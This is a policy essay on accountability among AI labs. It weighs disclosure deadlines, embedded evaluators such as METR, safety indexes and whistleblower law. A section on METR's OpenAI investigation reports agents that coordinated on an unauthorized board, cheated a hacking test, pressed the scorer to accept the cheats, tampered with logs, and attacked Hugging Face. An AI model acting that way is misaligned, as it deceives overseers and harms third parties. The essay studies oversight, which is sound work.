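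A neutral judge matters most when outsiders cannot check the facts. Project Zero mostly does without one because anyone with the right skills can test whether a reported flaw exists. When Roche and Bayer disagreed about what had happened at their meetings, outsiders had no such test, and without a panel the public would have had to choose which company to believe.

### What AI labs could copy

A lab could apply a version of Google's deadline to flaws in competitors' models. Suppose Alder finds a way to phrase questions that gets Birch's model to help with a nerve agent. Alder could send Birch the conversation, announce a week later that it had reported a serious flaw, and publish again after 30 days.

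Alder would have to keep the phrasing secret, however. Project Zero publishes its technical details partly because they help other people defend themselves, but a chatbot's users can do little to protect people from a nerve agent. Instead, a government institute could repeat the test and confirm the result. If Birch had released the model's weights, it could not fix the copies that people had already downloaded, so a deadline would achieve much less.

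Alder and Birch may also disagree about whether Birch has fixed the flaw. Birch might block one phrase while a slightly different one still gets the dangerous answer. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero often exchanged several messages with a vendor over whether a flaw was fixed, which is one reason it now publishes on a set date regardless. Alder could also publish on a set date and report how often Birch's new version gives the dangerous answer.

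Labs could copy the public list even more easily. Alder could record when each lab released a model, when it published the system card, and the number of days between. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a gap of about three weeks in 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 would have started with a blank system card date. Alder could publish these entries without calling xAI reckless. The list would not show whether the tests were any good, and a lab could improve its score by publishing a thin document on time. Still, the list would treat every lab alike, as long as Alder included its own models.

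A panel like the British one would be harder to set up for AI labs because they have no common code for it to apply. It could begin by holding each lab to its own safety framework. If Birch had promised to test every new model for biological risks, Alder could complain that Birch had skipped a model, and the panel would ask Birch for the test results. The panel would find it harder to rule against a lab with a vague framework than one that had made clear promises, so it could give labs another reason to weaken their promises. The planned standards authority for frontier AI might avoid this if it sets common rules.

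The panel would also have to work much faster, because a ruling that takes 52 weeks would often concern a model that the lab had already replaced. The panel would also need the power to demand internal records. British drug companies mostly argue about advertisements, articles and meetings, and a competitor can often collect some evidence about these itself. Alder has no such evidence about Birch's security or unreleased models.

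A lab doesn't need a new institution to treat its own failures and its rivals' equally. When Lynch and colleagues described Gemini's sabotage on an Anthropic research blog, they included the Claude models' misbehaviour too. Google goes further by having a team that keeps publishing Google's failures on the same terms as everyone else's. A lab that wanted to copy this would have to let its researchers announce that one of its own models was overdue for a fix, even in the week of a big release.

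## Does the restraint weaken external accountability?

A lab is externally accountable if people outside it can learn what it does, judge it, and make it bear the consequences. The argument that rivals' restraint weakens this accountability goes as follows:

1. Rival labs know things about each other's safety practices that regulators and the public don't.
2. By holding back criticism, they keep that knowledge from regulators and the public.
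3. Nobody else supplies it.
4. So outsiders are worse at holding labs to account than they would be if rivals spoke up.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that a lab changes its behaviour or pays some price when a rival does speak up.

### What rivals know

Rivals are better than most outsiders at interpreting a lab's documents, but they rarely have secret facts about it. Expert reading can expose weak evidence, as it did when METR, the non-profit that tests models for several labs, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted a missing answer as a no. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions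 and framing.

METR had some unpublished material, but an OpenAI researcher who has run similar surveys could probably have raised several of these objections from the published text alone. OpenAI's chief executive did criticize Anthropic in public that spring, but over its marketing.

Even the best reader can't find what a public report leaves out. According to the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version, which gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed twofold. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration"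 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A competitor with only the public version could not have discovered the difference.

Former employees are the exception, since they do know a lab's secrets, but they owe it confidentiality.

A lab that stays silent in public may also still raise concerns with regulators. Alder can call the European Commission's AI Office about Birch. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let any member of the public, including Birch's competitors, report a critical safety incident. No lab is publicly known to have reported a rival in either way, though such contacts would normally stay confidential. The argument that restraint weakens accountability therefore applies more to the public than to regulators, and more to the loss of rivals' expert judgement than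 to the loss of hidden facts.

### What happened after rivals spoke up

xAI offers the best evidence that criticism works. On August 20, 2025, about five weeks after Barak and Marks had complained about Grok 4's missing system card, xAI published one, along with a revised safety framework. The card reported tests of the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, which Barak had said were missing.

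But xAI had other reasons to publish. It had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt a safety framework, released only a draft in February 2025, and then missed its own deadline for the final version. At the end of July it said it would sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the EU's rules for such models began to apply on August 2. Journalists were still asking about the antisemitic posts. The two researchers may have led xAI to publish sooner, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

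The documents did not satisfy outside graders for long, either. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, according to Axios. xAI had not answered the institute's survey, so the grade may partly reflect secrecy.

Amodei's memo about OpenAI's Pentagon contract is a clearer case of misleading timing. The Information published the memo on Wednesday, March 4, 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that by Tuesday morning OpenAI was already renegotiating the contract to prohibit domestic surveillance of Americans, so the leak can't have caused the renegotiation. Altman had told his staff that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Word of the memo could have reached OpenAI earlier, but OpenAI was under plenty of pressure without it. Its employees were protesting,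 one of its researchers posted that he didn't think "this deal was worth it", and Claude had reached the top of Apple's App Store.

The new terms also left much of Amodei's complaint unresolved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called them a significant improvement regarding surveillance but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. Amodei had also argued that technical safeguards inside a model can't detect how the military will use its answers, a limitation that changing the contract can't fix.

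After the Hugging Face break-in, Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both pressed OpenAI for details. By late August, Greenblatt had been inside OpenAI to look for them himself. Hugging Face, Congress and the press were also pressuring OpenAI, so it is impossible to say how much a competitor's request added to that pressure.

These cases suggest that a rival's criticism can at most reinforce pressure from other people, which weakens the argument that restraint reduces accountability. But there are few cases, and a lab might respond differently to regular criticism than to an occasional remark.

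### What METR found at OpenAI

Greenblatt, working as a contractor for METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary for Redwood that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used it. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked throughout the hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

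Earlier accounts suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). No rival lab had told the public anything comparable, and probably none could have. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident, so lawmakers did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

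But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to 13, and the investigators worked mostly within those dates, so they could have missed a great deal outside them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, every week or two from late August to mid-October journalists revealed a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions.

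### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators was meant to give outsiders more lasting access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Under the terms InternetUA reports, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in a few predetermined categories, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. These terms restrict Anthropic more than earlier ones did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026)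 explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, though it removed nothing.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the whole arrangement. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. Karpf argues that the monitoring doesn't work without that threat. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator at the next desk who earns a fifth as much for the same work will eventually apply for one. He expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

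The comparison with Andersen is imperfect, because Enron paid Andersen and Anthropic doesn't pay METR. Amodei also agrees that the arrangement should become compulsory, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Karpf's point about penalties still applies until Congress passes such a law.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) adds objections about METR itself. Gyges thinks the most serious is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars.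 It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, though Gyges has no proof that the money was intended for METR from the start. The objection Gyges ranks last is that METR's evaluation isn't real regulation, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

### The November reports

METR soon had a chance to show whether these ties had softened its judgement. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its conclusions on November 5, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

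METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included findings that were awkward for Anthropic. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published this in the month of the company's share sale.

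Readers could not check much of the reasoning, though. For this work Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR's friendships and funding therefore matter, because the public has to trust its judgement.

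Anthropic's reason also explains why rivals could never have done this job. The figures that would help the public judge how fast Anthropic is moving would also help OpenAI catch up, so Anthropic would never show them to OpenAI, though an independent evaluator at least gets to see them.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

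On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement, but a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose this.

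### Government testers and safety indexes

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need the labs' money. It tests frontier models, sometimes before their release, and publishes some results with the models' names. Its July figures showed how often OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated, the sort of comparison neither company was making. But it has no legal power to demand an unreleased model or to delay a launch. A lab that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating, though the institute could still test whatever the lab sells to the public.

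The Future of Life Institute can compile most of its index without inside access to the companies. Seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", although he has an obvious interest in believing this. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a lab with a bad grade can dismiss them as opponents, but they aren't criticizing it to sell a competing product.

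The labs that don't take part in these assessments are often the ones that most need them. xAI didn't answer the index's survey or take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rivals can criticize a lab without its consent, as they did with xAI in July 2025. So the claim that only rivals supply what they know is weakest for Anthropic, which METR has studied repeatedly, and strongest for a lab that gives outsiders no access.

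### Disclosure and whistleblower law

Laws can apply to labs that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. The table compares what the main outside bodies can see and what they can force a lab to do.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | Nothing; Anthropic can end the access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Released models, and others that labs share | Nothing |
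| Future of Life Institute | Public documents and survey answers | Nothing |
| California | Reports that developers must file, and whistleblowers' complaints | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models, on demand | Fines of up to 3 percent of revenue; withdrawal of a model |

Besides its disclosure rules, SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the status of their reports.

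The protection covers complaints to these recipients about one's own employer. It doesn't cover a post on X, and it does little for an engineer who has moved from Birch to Alder. The public will also learn less than the state. From January 2027 California will publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblowers' reports, so a reader may learn that something went wrong but not at which lab.

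Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who tell a public body about a substantial danger to public safety.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of the most capable models, evaluate the models, and punish violations. The EU's whistleblower rules now also cover violations of the AI Act, and they protect both current and former employees. They protect someone who goes to the press if she has first reported the violation and the authorities have not acted in time, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. An engineer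 who moved from Birch to Alder might be able to use these rules, at least if she worked in Europe, but it is doubtful that they would help her much in San Francisco.

All these laws depend on someone noticing that a lab has broken them. A small government office might miss a weak test in a long system card, even if a rival's researcher would spot it quickly, so rivals' judgement is still somewhat useful even when the laws are good.

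### Would criticism inform people or confuse them?

Defenders of restraint can argue that criticism from competitors would mostly be uninformative. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If one lab says that a rival's model is dangerously misaligned, nobody can easily prove the claim wrong, and the rival can say the same about the first lab's model.

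METR's figures on Anthropic illustrate the problem. On one index of test scores, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A hostile competitor could quote 2.9 and accuse Anthropic of racing, while Anthropic could quote 1.1 and answer that little had changed. Both numbers would come from an independent source, and most readers would learn little from the exchange.

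This is a good reason to distrust sweeping accusations, but not to stay silent about simple facts. Anyone can check whether a system card exists, or whether a survey counted a missing answer as a no. Cotra wants labs to publish more of the evidence so that outsiders don't have to rely on "opaque judgment"; she doesn't conclude that people should say less. Competitors are among the few people qualified to argue about that evidence in detail, and their arguments can help a young science develop better methods.

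A second worry is that accusations would end private cooperation. If Alder denounces Birch, Birch may stop warning Alder about flaws that affect both their models. The risk is real, but METR's experience suggests it is easy to exaggerate. METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning by name in May 2026, and by August METR staff had much deeper access to the company. However, METR is an evaluator rather than a competitor, and Anthropic gains from looking open. OpenAI would get less credit for tolerating the same criticism from Google.

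Criticism might also discourage candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports, but found that the August one revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it "rather alarming". If competitors had used every admission to attack Anthropic, its next report might have been shorter. But rivals can instead criticise the labs that disclose least, as Barak and Marks did with xAI.

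People who defend restraint also say that if labs criticized each other, the public would hear only marketing. But the public already hears a good deal of marketing, since each lab describes its own safety work. A competitor's reply would be just as self-interested, but the two companies would at least have opposing interests, like lawyers in court. The comparison fails if no impartial party judges their claims, or if all the companies benefit from the same omission, as with their weakened promises to pause.

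Amodei claims to influence rivals without criticizing them. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes in the November essay, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders can't check this. Even if he is right, when a rival improves quietly, the public doesn't learn what was wrong before and may trust the rival's next model too much.

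### Alternatives to open accusation

Labs could let an evaluator run the same tests on all their models and publish the results side by side, so that no company would have to accuse another. The labs would have to provide some access and computing power. The tests could also reward labs for training their models to do well on known tests. When METR included models from all developers in its index, the acceleration it measured fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. One explanation it gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If so, a public ranking would make Anthropic look worse for tuning less. Evaluators can keep the tests secret to prevent this, but then readers again have to trust the evaluators.

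METR has proposed something closer to an accident investigation. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious in more depth, according to The Decoder. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of such cases across the major companies. The workload would be manageable. If 40 cases each took three people six days, as the investigation at OpenAI did, the total would be 720 working days, or about three years' work for one person. Protecting secrets would be harder, since each investigator would see a lab's unreleased models and the details of its training. METR says it had two security incidents in 2026, and that in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. The investigations would also be worth little unless someone other than the lab chose the cases and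 the dates.

A formal complaint route would let one lab tell a regulator that a rival had skipped a test, and the rival would have to answer with evidence. The EU's AI Act already provides a limited version, which lets a company that builds another developer's model into its own product file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. Microsoft, which uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, could presumably do so, but a lab that uses only its own models could not. Opening the route to every competitor would invite tactical complaints, such as one filed in the week a rival launches a product. The regulator could keep a complaint confidential until it ruled and charge the losing company a fee, as the regulator for British drug companies does. It would also need staff who understand the tests, whom the labs are also trying to hire.

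The law could go furthest by requiring labs to report serious dangers they find in a rival's model. A lab that reported a rival would then only be obeying the law, so its researchers would have less reason to fear looking biased or vindictive. But a duty that begins when a lab discovers a problem gives the lab a reason not to look, and its lawyers might stop it from testing rivals' models at all. The duty could also discourage a rival from warning the lab about a flaw, since the lab would have to report it. An exemption for information the rival had shared would remove this last problem, but the rival could abuse it by mentioning a flaw just before the lab's own testers found it.
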